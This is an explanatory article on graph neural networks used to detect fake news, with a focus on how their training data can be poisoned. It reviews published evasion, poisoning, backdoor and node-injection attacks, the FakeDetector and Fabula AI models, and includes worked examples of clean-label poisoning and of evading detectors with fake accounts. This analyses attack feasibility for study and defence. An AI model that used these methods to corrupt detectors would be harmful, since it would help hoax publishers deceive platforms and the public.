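# Graph neural networks in fake-news detection, malware detection and recommendation, and the risk of poisoned training data

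## What graph neural networks compute and how their training data can be poisoned

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects and the links between them. The model represents each object by combining that object's description with the descriptions of the objects it links to. Researchers have proposed GNNs for detecting fake news from who writes and shares it, detecting malware from the calls between a program's functions, and recommending items from what users have clicked or saved. In all of these uses, some of the data comes from people who gain when the model errs, such as the publisher of a hoax, the author of a malicious app, or a seller who wants a product at the top of the list. These people may try to corrupt the data the model learns from, an attack called poisoning. How much they can achieve depends on how the GNN computes its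 answers and which parts of the data an outsider can alter.

### Message passing

The things in a graph are called nodes. On a social platform, the nodes might be accounts and posts, with a link between an account and each post it shared. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it, such as an account's age or number of followers. Some nodes also have a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "real" or "fake". Labels are usually scarce because a person has to supply them.

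By 2017 several groups had built neural networks for graphs, each with its own notation. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight of these models were variants of one procedure, message passing. It runs in rounds, and in each round every node $v$ updates its numbers by the same rule:

$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_u^t, h_v^t, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

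Here $h_v^t$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$ after $t$ rounds, starting with the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $u$ is one of them, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the link between $u$ and $v$. The message function $M_t$ turns each neighbour's current numbers into a message, the sum adds the messages up, and the update function $U_t$ combines the total with $v$'s current numbers. Training sets the parameters of $M_t$ and $U_t$. After one round, a node's numbers reflect its neighbours, after two rounds they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

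The graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual target in the attack literature, is a simple case of Gilmer and colleagues' scheme. Each message is the neighbour's representation multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where $\deg$ counts a node's links. The update multiplies the sum of the messages by a learned matrix and sets negative results to zero. If two accounts share a post, and one has shared nothing else while the other has shared a hundred posts, the first account's message to the post has ten times the weight of the second's. This matters for security because a GCN of this kind starts by giving new accounts, which have few links, more weight per link than established ones.

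What the model does with the final representations depends on the task. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, sort tasks by the part of the graph that carries the label:

- Labelling a node. A news post is one node in a large graph, and the model turns its final representation into a probability for "real" and one for "fake".
- Labelling a whole graph. An app is a graph by itself, with functions as nodes and calls as links. A further step, the readout, condenses all the final node representations into one vector for the app. It has to give the same result in whatever order the nodes come.
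- Predicting a link. A recommender estimates how likely a link is between a user and an item that the user has not yet clicked or saved.

In every case, the model's prediction for one node depends on other nodes. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, call this both a core strength of such models and a major vulnerability, since an attacker can change the prediction for a node without touching its features or its links. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguish the target node, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the model's prediction for another account that he does not control. This kind of attack does not work on a trained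 classifier that judges each item alone, because changing other items does not affect its prediction.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The American standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes an input so that the model errs on it.

Suppose a crude detector gives each post the mean suspicion score of the accounts that shared it, and flags any post above 0.5. A hoax with 4 sharers, each with suspicion 0.9, scores 0.9. If an attacker has 6 clean-looking accounts, each with suspicion 0.1, share it too, the mean falls to (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.42, and the hoax passes. If the hoax already had 100 sharers at 0.9, the same 6 accounts would lower the mean only to about 0.85, and the attacker would need 150 of them to reach 0.42. This kind of evasion therefore takes few accounts while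 a post is new or obscure, and more as real people share it. A trained GNN uses learned weights instead of a plain mean, and published attacks on news detectors measure how much of the effect remains. The attack doesn't change the detector, so the post would be flagged again if the 6 accounts were removed.

Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the model. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples.

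Now suppose the same detector learns its threshold from training data. Posts labelled real have a mean score of 0.2 and posts labelled fake have a mean of 0.8, so the detector sets its threshold at the midpoint, 0.5. The attacker arranges for a fifth of the posts labelled real to score 0.8. The mean for real posts rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the midpoint rises to 0.56, and a fake post scoring 0.53 now passes, although the attacker did not alter it. Other people's fake posts scoring between 0.50 and 0.56 also pass.

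The attacker also didn't need to falsify any labels. He could use clean-label poisoning, publishing true stories that fact-checkers would correctly mark as real and having disreputable accounts share them. If he instead got hoaxes marked as real and changed nothing else, that would be what *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data poisoning, calls a label-flip attack. A fifth of all real posts is a lot to poison, though. In this toy model, the threshold moves by 0.3 times the poisoned share, so poisoning 1% of the real posts shifts it by only 0.003. In some experiments on actual GNNs, small poisoned shares do much more damage than this linear relationship suggests.

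A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. On graphs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker attaches the trigger to some training nodes or graphs and gives them the label he wants. The trained model then assigns that label to anything that carries the trigger. The trigger might be a small ring of accounts that link to each other in an unusual way. Since the model behaves normally on everything else, an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

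### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who poisons has to predict what training will do with his changes. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})\big)$$

$G$ is the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ the altered one, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of altered graphs that the attacker can produce. $f_\theta$ is the GNN with parameters $\theta$. The right-hand side describes the platform, which trains in good faith on whatever data it holds and picks the parameters $\theta^*$ with the smallest training error. The left-hand side describes the attacker, who picks the graph in $\Phi(G)$ that makes the trained model err most in the way he wants, as measured by $L_{\text{atk}}$. In evasion, the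 parameters are already fixed by training on the clean graph, so the right-hand side drops out and the attacker has a single-level problem to solve.

The attacker's budget, the number of accounts, links or training examples he may add or change, limits $\Phi(G)$. Certified defences also depend on this number, because they guarantee that no attack below a given size can change a prediction. Many papers allow at most $\Delta$ changed links. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid changes that leave a node with no links or noticeably shift the distribution of link counts, arguing that an operator would spot them.

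An attacker who can make only a few changes to a graph still has too many options to try one by one. Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 nodes and therefore about 3.7 million pairs that the attacker could link or unlink. There are nearly seven trillion ways to choose two of those pairs, and the attacker would have to retrain the model to see the effect of each choice.

Zügner and Günnemann get round this with a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for a target whose internals he does not know. Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN with most of the non-linear steps removed. They train it for a fixed number of steps, then work backwards through those steps to score each possible link by how a small change to it would affect the attacker's loss after training. They change the link with the highest score, recompute the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out. The damage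 carried over to separate, full models trained on the altered graphs. These graphs could make GNNs perform worse than a simple baseline that ignores links.

The attacker knows nothing about the target model, but in the main set-up he sees every node's features, every link and all the training labels, and he can add or delete a link between any two nodes. Hardly anyone outside a platform has that much access. In other experiments he sees only part of the data. Results of this kind show how fragile the model is, but not who could exploit that fragility.

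### When one graph serves both training and prediction

Graph research often departs from the definitions above, which assume that training ends before the model makes predictions on separate data. In the transductive setting, the training graph already contains the nodes the model will have to label, with their links and features but without their labels. In the inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training.

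Zügner and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the usual categories of evasion and poisoning fit the transductive case badly. Changing a node that awaits its label also changes the model's training data, so an attack on test data is also a poisoning attack. They regarded pure evasion, in which the model's parameters stay fixed, as unrealistic in this setting. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds that if the adversary changes the graph only after training, the setting is strictly speaking inductive, even when no new node has appeared. *EvA* (2025) warns that a model can look robust in a transductive test merely because it has memorised the clean graph.

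The results depend heavily on the setting. Erdogan and colleagues attacked a GCN on two citation graphs with a budget equal to 5% of the links, and measured the share of test nodes the model still labelled correctly. Their combined attack split the budget equally between poisoning and evasion.

| Graph and setting | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, test nodes in the training graph | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
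| Cora, test nodes added later | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| CiteSeer, test nodes in the training graph | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| CiteSeer, test nodes added later | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Evasion does about the same damage in both settings, but poisoning loses most of its effect when the test nodes arrive later with clean links. This is probably because the tampered links in the transductive rows are still in place when the model makes its predictions, so the "poisoning" figure includes much of what would otherwise count as evasion. Poisoning that acts only through the model's parameters looks much weaker here, though it can still make evasion more damaging, as the combined column shows.

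On a third graph, PubMed, with the test nodes in the training graph, poisoning cut the GCN's score from 0.78 to 0.12, and the combined attack cut it to 0.03. PubMed has 19,717 nodes, of which the experimenters gave the model 60 with labels. They attributed the collapse to this scarcity of labels, since a few changed links can cut most nodes off from any label. A platform with few fact-checked posts and many unchecked ones has a roughly similar scarcity.

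Live services fall between the two settings because their training graph contains last week's posts and accounts, while today's attach to it after training. This matters to a disagreement over whether evasion or poisoning is easier. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that evasion is easier, because an attacker can more easily have bots send friend requests on Facebook than gain access to Facebook's training process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* holds that poisoning is often more practical on graphs. The Facebook example supports the case for evasion only if the bots cannot affect the training data. If the company trains on the same friendship graph, accepted requests enter the training data at the next run, so the attacker can poison it without access to the training process.

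Retraining closes that loop. *Curie* (2016), a paper on protecting another kind of classifier, describes the common arrangement, in which the system stores incoming data in a buffer and retrains at set intervals or whenever performance drops. Some of the data in the buffer comes from adversaries.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the consequences for a very simple detector, with no graph involved. It keeps a mean $c$ of past traffic and flags anything further than a distance $r$ from it. The attacker cannot edit stored data; he can only send more. So he sends a point $x$ that lies just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack he eventually wants to get through. The detector accepts the point and updates its mean, in one version by

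$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

where $n$ is the number of points that the detector keeps in its working set. Each accepted point drags the mean by $r/n$, and the attacker repeats this until his real attack falls within the boundary. With a fixed $n$ the number of points he needs grows only in proportion to the distance. If the detector never forgets anything, $n$ keeps growing, the steps shrink, and the number of points grows exponentially, as Nelson and Joseph had shown earlier. A detector with a short memory adapts faster to honest change and is easier to lead astray. Kloft and Laskov also proved that a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic can put a strict upper bound on how far he gets, however long he keeps at it.

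If the platform treats every unflagged post as real when it next trains the detector, the hoax that slipped through at 0.42 enters the training data with the wrong label. If such hoaxes made up a fifth of the posts labelled real, the real mean would rise from 0.2 to 0.244 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.522, making the detector more lenient. If fact-checkers instead caught the hoaxes first, and these hoaxes made up a fifth of the posts labelled fake, the fake mean would drop to 0.724 and the threshold to 0.462. The detector would then be stricter and would wrongly flag some honest posts.

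### Adding accounts instead of changing links

Many early attacks rewired links between existing nodes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, objected that on a real social network this means breaching the database or persuading members to add and drop particular friends. An outsider can much more easily create fake accounts and send friend requests, some of which real users will accept. In this attack, called node injection, the attacker adds new nodes, chooses their features, and links them to each other or to existing nodes using at most $\Delta$ links. He doesn't change any links between existing nodes. Instead of creating accounts, he can also buy established ones or hire their owners.

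Jiang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, accept the economic case for using fake nodes but doubt that crude ones would last, since a simple outlier detector would remove an account that posts spam all day. So they generate fake nodes with features similar to those of real nodes, give them about as few links as real nodes have, and keep their number below 1% of the graph.

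Both designs still assume the attacker has capabilities that someone with a batch of fake accounts may lack. Sun, Wang and colleagues let the attacker choose the training labels of the injected nodes, which is plausible where labels come from what users declare about themselves, but much less so where a fact-checker or fraud team assigns them. Jiang and colleagues use gradients from the victim model, which an outsider would have to approximate with a surrogate model.

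Node injection is evasion rather than poisoning when the model is already trained, as in *JANUS* (2025) and *PEANUT* (2026). *PEANUT* needs no surrogate model, but it needs access to the target model's internal representations of the nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) repeats the case against rewiring, because rewiring requires permission to modify existing parts of the graph and large-scale changes can easily be detected. A batch of fake accounts can evade a trained model at first and then poison it once it is retrained on them, with no further effort from the attacker.

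In malware detection, by contrast, an app's developer controls every function and call in that app's graph but none in any other app's. The developer can rewire the graph freely as long as the program still runs, but can affect the training data only by getting whole apps into the collection used to train the detector.

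## FakeDetector: rating news articles, authors and subjects together

FakeDetector is an early model for judging news from a graph, and outsiders control very little of the graph it learns from. In *FAKEDETECTOR*, Zhang, Dong and Yu (2018) set out to rate articles, their authors and their subjects together. They reasoned that an article from a trustworthy person deserves more credence, and that a person who keeps posting falsehoods deserves less. Zhang, Dong and Yu (2020) later published a four-page version at ICDE, a database conference. They tested this research prototype on a stored dataset and report no use in a live service.

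The FakeDetector paper calls its model a "deep diffusive network", but the model works by message passing. Ren and Zhang (2020) list it among GNNs in *Fake News Detection on News-Oriented Heterogeneous Information Networks through Hierarchical Graph Attention*. Zhang worked on both papers.

### The PolitiFact graph

The data comes from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims by elected officials and other people active in politics (Adair, *Principles of PolitiFact*, 2013). Each claim gets one of six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire.

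Zhang and colleagues collected 14,055 fact-checked tweets from PolitiFact's Twitter account. Each "article" in their data is therefore usually a single political statement, taken from a speech, a news report or a social media post. The graph links these articles to 3,634 creators, who made the statements, and 152 subjects, such as health and the economy. Every article has exactly one creator, and there are 48,756 links between articles and subjects, about 3.5 per article. The graph does not include readers or sharers.

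Most creators have fewer than 10 articles, while Barack Obama has about 599. Ratings vary considerably by creator and subject. About 69% of Donald Trump's statements in the data have one of the three false ratings, against less than 24% of Obama's. Of the 1,572 articles on health, 46.5% count as true, compared with 63.2% of those on the economy. A model can use such differences to predict a new statement's rating without using its text. Zhang and colleagues caution that the figures reflect only PolitiFact's political position.

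### How the model rates an article

The model first turns an article's text into numbers. It counts how often the article uses each word on a fixed list of words that tend to go with one kind of rating. For example, "income" and "tax" were common in true statements, and "gun" and "obamacare" in false ones. A recurrent neural network, which processes the text word by word and carries a running summary forward, produces a second set of numbers. The two sets form the article's feature vector, $x_i$. The model does the same with a subject's description and a creator's profile, which may give a job title, party, home state or employer.

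Every node then has a gated diffusive unit, which mixes these features with information from its neighbours. For article $i$, the unit takes in $x_i$, the mean $z_i$ of the current representations of the article's subjects, and the representation $t_i$ of its creator. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list entry by entry, so a 0 blocks an entry and a 1 lets it through. The forget gate $f_i$ acts on the subjects and the adjust gate $e_i$ on the creator:

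$$\tilde{z}_i = f_i \otimes z_i, \quad f_i = \sigma\big(W_f [x_i, z_i, t_i]\big) \qquad\qquad \tilde{t}_i = e_i \otimes t_i, \quad e_i = \sigma\big(W_e [x_i, z_i, t_i]\big)$$

Here $\otimes$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the matrices $W_f$ and $W_e$. Most of the information the model has gathered about health is irrelevant to an article about insurance premiums, and the forget gate can drop it. The adjust gate converts information about a person into information about an article.

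Two more gates, $g_i$ and $r_i$, computed from the same three inputs, decide how far to rely on the filtered versions:

$$\begin{aligned} h_i ={}& g_i \otimes r_i \otimes \tanh\big(W_u[x_i, \tilde{z}_i, \tilde{t}_i]\big) + (1-g_i) \otimes r_i \otimes \tanh\big(W_u[x_i, z_i, \tilde{t}_i]\big) \\ &+ g_i \otimes (1-r_i) \otimes \tanh\big(W_u[x_i, \tilde{z}_i, t_i]\big) + (1-g_i) \otimes (1-r_i) \otimes \tanh\big(W_u[x_i, z_i, t_i]\big) \end{aligned}$$

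Each of the four terms uses a different combination of filtered and unfiltered inputs, and their weights always add up to 1. If $g_i$ is 0.8 and $r_i$ is 0.5 in some entry, the weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The terms with filtered subjects then have a total weight of 0.8, and those with the filtered creator have a total weight of 0.5.

Creators and subjects have units of the same design. Both connect only to articles, so the model fills the spare input with zeros. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many rounds of information exchange they run.

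Finally, the model turns each node's $h$ into six probabilities, one per rating. Training minimises a single loss over all three types of node:

$$\min_{W}\; L(\text{articles}) + L(\text{creators}) + L(\text{subjects}) + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}(W)$$

Each $L$ sums the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct rating, over all training nodes of that type. The last term discourages large parameters. Because the representations of creators and articles feed into one another, a wrong label on a creator can also change how the trained model rates articles.

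### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues split the articles, creators and subjects into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until each part had been the test set. They repeated this with fractions of the training data, from 10% upwards. The methods they compared with FakeDetector included text classifiers, methods that use only the links, and TriFN, which combines news content with relationships between users, news and publishers.

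With 10% of the training data, or roughly 1,265 articles, FakeDetector chose the correct rating out of six for 28% of test articles. In the two-class version, which counts Half True and above as true, its accuracy was 63%. Zhang and colleagues report that these results are more than 40% and more than 14.5% better, respectively, than those of the other methods. Those margins must be relative, since an accuracy 40 percentage points below 28% would be negative.

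The margins sound large because the other methods did badly. *Adversarial Active Learning based Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network for Fake News Detection* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counts 7,590 real and 6,465 fake articles in the same data, and 2,765 in Half True, the largest of the six classes. Always answering "real" would therefore be right 54% of the time, and always answering "Half True" would be right 20% of the time. The margins imply that the best competitors scored at most about 55% and 20%, so they had learned almost nothing.

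Ren and Zhang later ran FakeDetector on the same graph alongside their own model, HGAT. Their six-class accuracies include these:

| Method | 20% of articles for training | 80% of articles for training |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (text only) | 0.197 | 0.219 |
| Label propagation (links only) | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| GCN | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| FakeDetector | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| HGAT | 0.256 | 0.267 |

FakeDetector also outperforms the older methods here, but by a smaller margin, and it never reaches the 28% reported in the first paper, even with more training articles. Ren and Zhang say their two-class results also differ from the original ones because they treated fake rather than real news as the class to find. That choice changes precision and recall, but not six-class accuracy.

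The GCN row shows that links do not help automatically. In the two-class test by Ren and colleagues, a GCN that ignored the difference between creators, subjects and articles found only 2.5% of the fake articles because it called nearly everything real. Its accuracy was still 56%. Their own model reached 62% with a fifth of the articles for training. (The "adversarial" in its name refers to a training method, not to an attack.)

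FakeDetector mislabels more than a third of articles in two-class classification even without an attack, so an attacker has little to gain from poisoning its training data.

### Who can change the data

PolitiFact's staff control almost everything in the graph. According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, its journalists search speeches, news stories, brochures and social media every day and choose the statements that seem most newsworthy and significant. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the reporter and an editor then agree on a rating. Two more editors join them, and the three editors vote, with two votes enough to decide. PolitiFact also files each statement under its subjects. A person with a thousand fake accounts could add links to this graph only if PolitiFact chose to check something one of those accounts had posted.

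Outsiders still have some influence over PolitiFact's data. Speakers choose their own words and can offer evidence for them. Facebook and TikTok flag posts for PolitiFact to check. Readers can also suggest claims by email, and PolitiFact often checks these. A campaign could therefore send in its opponent's worst statements and its own candidate's best ones, although the editors would decide which to check and how to rate them.

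Creators' profiles may be easier to tamper with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a detector could fetch them from the social network or from sources such as Wikipedia. People write their own social media profiles, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so outsiders can influence one of such a detector's inputs.

### How a creator's label follows from the articles

Zhang and colleagues compute the training labels of creators and subjects from PolitiFact's ratings of statements. They score each rating from 1 (Pants on Fire) to 6 (True), average the scores of a creator's articles, and round the average to the nearest rating.

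Take a creator with four articles, all rated False. His score is 2, and his label is False. If he then makes four statements that PolitiFact rates True, the score becomes

$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 4 \times 6}{8} = 4$$

and his label changes to Half True. In the two-class version, this moves him from the fake group to the real one. Three true statements would already have been enough, since 26/7 is about 3.7, which rounds to 4. In general, a creator whose $n$ articles are all rated False needs at least $0.6n$ True ratings to become Half True, so someone with 100 such articles would need 60. Most creators in the data have so few articles that a handful of new ratings could change their labels.

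Every rating in this example is correct, so this is a form of clean-label poisoning if the creator does it to deceive. Retraining on the creator's new label would push FakeDetector towards treating someone with his profile and history as credible. Even without retraining, his representation would take in the four true articles and affect the rating of whatever he publishes next. Nobody appears to have measured how much either effect would help his next false statement pass as true, and the gates could learn to discount his record.

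The plan also depends on PolitiFact checking the true statements. Its journalists consider, among other things, whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, and they return more often to people who repeatedly mislead. The creator would therefore do best with true statements that sound false, but he could not count on when they would be checked. A person who really has become more honest would leave the same record, so the two would be hard to distinguish with a filter for suspicious training data.

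An attacker would find it much harder to affect someone else's article. Each creator is linked only to his own articles, so his influence has to pass through a shared subject. The average subject has about 320 articles, and the average article has 3.5 subjects. If the model simply averaged at each step, one new article would make up about 1/1,100 of the subject information that another article receives. A rarely used subject would give the attacker more influence, but PolitiFact assigns the subjects too.

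The way Zhang and colleagues compute the labels also casts some doubt on their test results. They do not say whether they left the test articles out when they computed creators' scores. If they didn't, a creator whose only article is in the test set has the same label as that article, and the model could have learned that rating from the creator's label during training. Because so many creators have only a few articles, this could have raised the reported accuracy noticeably.

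### Attacks on related detectors, and graphs built from shares

A limited search found no published attack that poisons FakeDetector. The closest work concerns other kinds of detector. In *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) consider a detector that keeps learning from new data. The attacker wants it to misjudge a particular article that he cannot edit, so he poisons its training data. They tested the idea on logistic regression, a simple classifier with no graph, and found that its vulnerability depended on the model's complexity and the type of attack. An attacker could try the same thing against FakeDetector, but on the PolitiFact data he would first have to get his examples past the editors.

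Other attacks use fake shares, as in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023). *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) covers several graphs built from users' activity, including one that links users directly to news and one that records how an item spread. FakeDetector's PolitiFact graph has no links based on users' activity, so these attacks would have to manipulate it differently.

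Ren and Zhang's second dataset adds Twitter users to the graph. It contains 182 articles that the news site BuzzFeed had checked, 9 publishers and 15,257 users. Of its 25,422 links, 25,240 join an article to a user, presumably someone who shared it. More than 99% of the links therefore depend on what account holders chose to do, and an attacker could add more by sharing articles from accounts he controls. The labels are as hard to falsify as PolitiFact's, but the representation of every article now includes information from people no editor has vetted. Detectors that judge news by how it spreads depend on this kind of data.

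FakeDetector would lose much of its protection if a social platform ran it on its own posts. Zhang and colleagues define creators as the users who write the news, so anyone could add a creator by opening an account. Someone would also have to assign subjects to millions of posts, and if the platform used hashtags, authors would choose which subjects their posts link to. An author with a bad score could abandon the account and open a new one with no history instead of earning four True ratings.

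## Fabula AI and Twitter: judging news by how it spreads

Many more people share a story on social media than write it, and a detector can learn from how they share it. In *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) classified news stories by how they spread on Twitter (now X). Monti and his four co-authors all worked at Fabula AI, a London start-up that planned to sell the technology. Twitter bought the company in June 2019.

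### From fact-checks to propagation graphs

Monti and colleagues took their labels from the archives of three fact-checkers, Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed. They dropped claims with mixed verdicts, such as those in the middle of PolitiFact's scale, so the model was never trained or tested on them. They collected the web addresses cited in each remaining fact-check and kept those that someone had tweeted. Trained annotators then compared each page with the claim. A page that repeated the claim got the fact-checkers' verdict as its label, and a page that denied it got the opposite.

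This gave them 1,129 web addresses for 1,084 claims, so one address roughly stands for one story. They then gathered each story's cascades, each consisting of a tweet that links to the story and all the retweets of that tweet. The data has 158,951 cascades from May 2013 to January 2018, involving 202,375 users with about 2.4 million social connections between them. The average story had about 141 cascades, but the average cascade had only 2.79 tweets, so stories spread mostly because many people posted the link separately.

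From the cascades the researchers built a propagation graph for each story, which records who shared it and from whom. Each node is a tweet or retweet together with its author. A link joins two nodes if either author follows the other, or if the story passed between them. Twitter's data connects every retweet to the original tweet, even when the person saw it through someone else, so Monti and colleagues estimated the path with two rules:

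- If the retweeter follows anyone who has already posted in the cascade, the story came from the most recent of those people.
- If not, it came from the earlier poster with the most followers.

Suppose Ana tweets a link to a news story, Ben retweets it, and then Carla does. If Carla follows both of them, the graph shows the story passing from Ben to Carla. If she follows neither and Ana has more followers than Ben, the graph shows the story passing from Ana to Carla.

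Each node has features from four groups: the user's profile, their activity, the network and spread (such as follower counts and retweet times), and the words of the tweet. The model runs two rounds of message passing with attention, so it learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The weight can depend on the kind of link, so following someone may count differently from retweeting them. The model then applies a readout and computes one score for "true" and one for "fake".

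FakeDetector puts all its articles in one graph, whereas here each story has its own, so adding a fake share to one story does not change the graphs of the others. The fake share can affect how the model judges other stories only if the altered story is in the training data. This makes evasion and poisoning easier to tell apart than in a shared graph.

### Accuracy and early detection

Monti and colleagues report their results as ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fake story a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. They tested the model on whole stories, using all of each story's cascades, and on single cascades.

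| | Whole stories | Single cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1,129 | 5,976 |
| Share labelled true | 83% | 82% |
| ROC AUC | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Time until performance levels off | about 15 hours | about 7 hours |
| Effect of ageing | slight drop after 180 days | 4% lower after 260 days |

The single-cascade test leaves out cascades with fewer than six tweets because they showed too little of a pattern. This removes 96% of the cascades, so the 88.3% result applies only to the few tweets that spread unusually well.

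The model works well without the text of the tweets, and did 4% better on single cascades when the text was left out. Fifteen popular stories supplied a fifth of all cascades, and the model had apparently memorised the wording of tweets about them. The two most useful groups of features covered user profiles and the network and spread, and the model could reach nearly 90% with a subset of the features. It therefore uses information about who shares a story as well as how the story spreads. It probably helps that, in this data, users who mostly shared true stories and users who mostly shared fake ones formed two fairly separate communities.

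To test early detection, Monti and colleagues cut the cascades off at different points between 0 and 24 hours and trained a separate model for each. Performance jumped once the model could see the first hour of sharing. For whole stories, it passed 90% after about two hours and levelled off at 15 hours, when a story already had 86% of its first day's spread. A platform that wants to limit the damage therefore has to act much earlier, while the graph is small and a few added accounts have more effect on the result.

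A separate test gave weaker results. In *Fake News Detection on Twitter Using Propagation Structures* (2020), Meyers, Weiss and Spanakis took 347 fake and 310 real stories from PolitiFact and found tweets about them by searching for words from the headlines. Their GNN reached 73.3% accuracy, while a random forest, a standard classifier that doesn't take a graph as input, reached 87% using eight manually designed measures of how the stories spread.

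This doesn't refute the earlier result. Twitter's download limits kept Meyers and colleagues from collecting follower links, and they tried only one network design. The random forest's most useful measure was the time between the first and last tweet about a story, which averaged 1,338 days for real news and 321 for fake. A platform cannot wait that long to judge a story, and some of those spans were wrong because the searches had returned unrelated tweets. Still, the test gives reason to doubt that a GNN will beat simpler methods when the follower graph is missing.

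### Why the detector needs retraining

In the main tests, the training and test stories came from the same years. To see whether the model got worse with time, Monti and colleagues trained it on earlier stories and tested it on the last 20%, in overlapping time windows, and measured the gap between the average dates of the two sets. On whole stories, the model got slightly worse only after a gap of 180 days, which they attribute to changes in how news spreads and how users behave. On single cascades, it lost 4% after 260 days. They think it held up better on cascades because it had to learn simpler patterns.

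These losses are small, and the measurement is rough because a window held only 73 stories on average, of which about 12 would be fake at the dataset's usual ratio.

The model's parameters reflect how Twitter users behaved up to the end of the training period. People join and leave, follow new accounts and change their habits, so the operator has to keep retraining the model on recent, labelled stories. On these figures, retraining twice a year might be enough. However, nobody was trying to fool this detector between 2013 and 2018. If a platform used it, hoax publishers would have a reason to change how their stories spread, and its accuracy would probably fall faster.

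Each retraining also brings in new, unvetted shares, and there are few labelled stories. The average training set had 677, about 113 of them fake, so someone who interfered with the spread of 11 fact-checked hoaxes would affect about a tenth of the fake examples. This would be clean-label poisoning, since the labels would still be correct, but the attacker would have to guess which hoaxes the fact-checkers would pick.

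### Fabula's product and Twitter's purchase

NVIDIA's *Fabula AI Develops A New Algorithm to Stop Fake News* reports Fabula's claim that its algorithm could recognise fake news with 93% accuracy within 2 to 20 hours of publication. This is probably the 92.7% from the research, since both used similar amounts of Twitter data. But that figure is a ROC AUC, which is a different measure from accuracy. Calling every story true would give 83% accuracy on Monti and colleagues' data, but a ROC AUC of only 50%.

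The difference matters because a platform has to choose a score above which it flags a story. A detector with an AUC of 93% might catch 85% of fake stories while wrongly flagging 15% of true ones. Among 1,000 stories of which 170 are fake, it would flag about 145 fake stories and 125 true ones. If only 10 were fake, it would flag 8 or 9 fake stories and about 149 true ones. It could help people choose which stories to check, but a platform could hardly use it to label news without human review.

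NVIDIA also reported that the algorithm was still in development and that Fabula had not tested it commercially. In April 2019, Fabula's chief scientist, Michael Bronstein, told Cassauwers about a first prototype (*Can artificial intelligence help end fake news?*, 2019). The team hoped to launch a product by the end of that year for customers including media companies such as Facebook and Twitter. Twitter bought Fabula before the launch (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter acquires deep learning startup Fabula AI to fight fake news*, 2019). Fabula had also planned to open its technology to other companies' applications, but Global University Venturing's *Twitter absorbs Fabula AI* (2019) said it was unclear what would happen to that plan.

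Twitter said Fabula's team would join its machine-learning researchers and study the graph of tweets, retweets and likes. The first aim was to improve "the health of the conversation", and later ones included stopping spam and abuse. Twitter also expected the work to improve its timeline and recommendations. It did not mention fake news in the announcement or promise to launch Fabula's detector.

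A limited search found no evidence that the detector ever ran in Twitter's live service. The purchase is not evidence that it did, since a company may buy a start-up for its staff or research.

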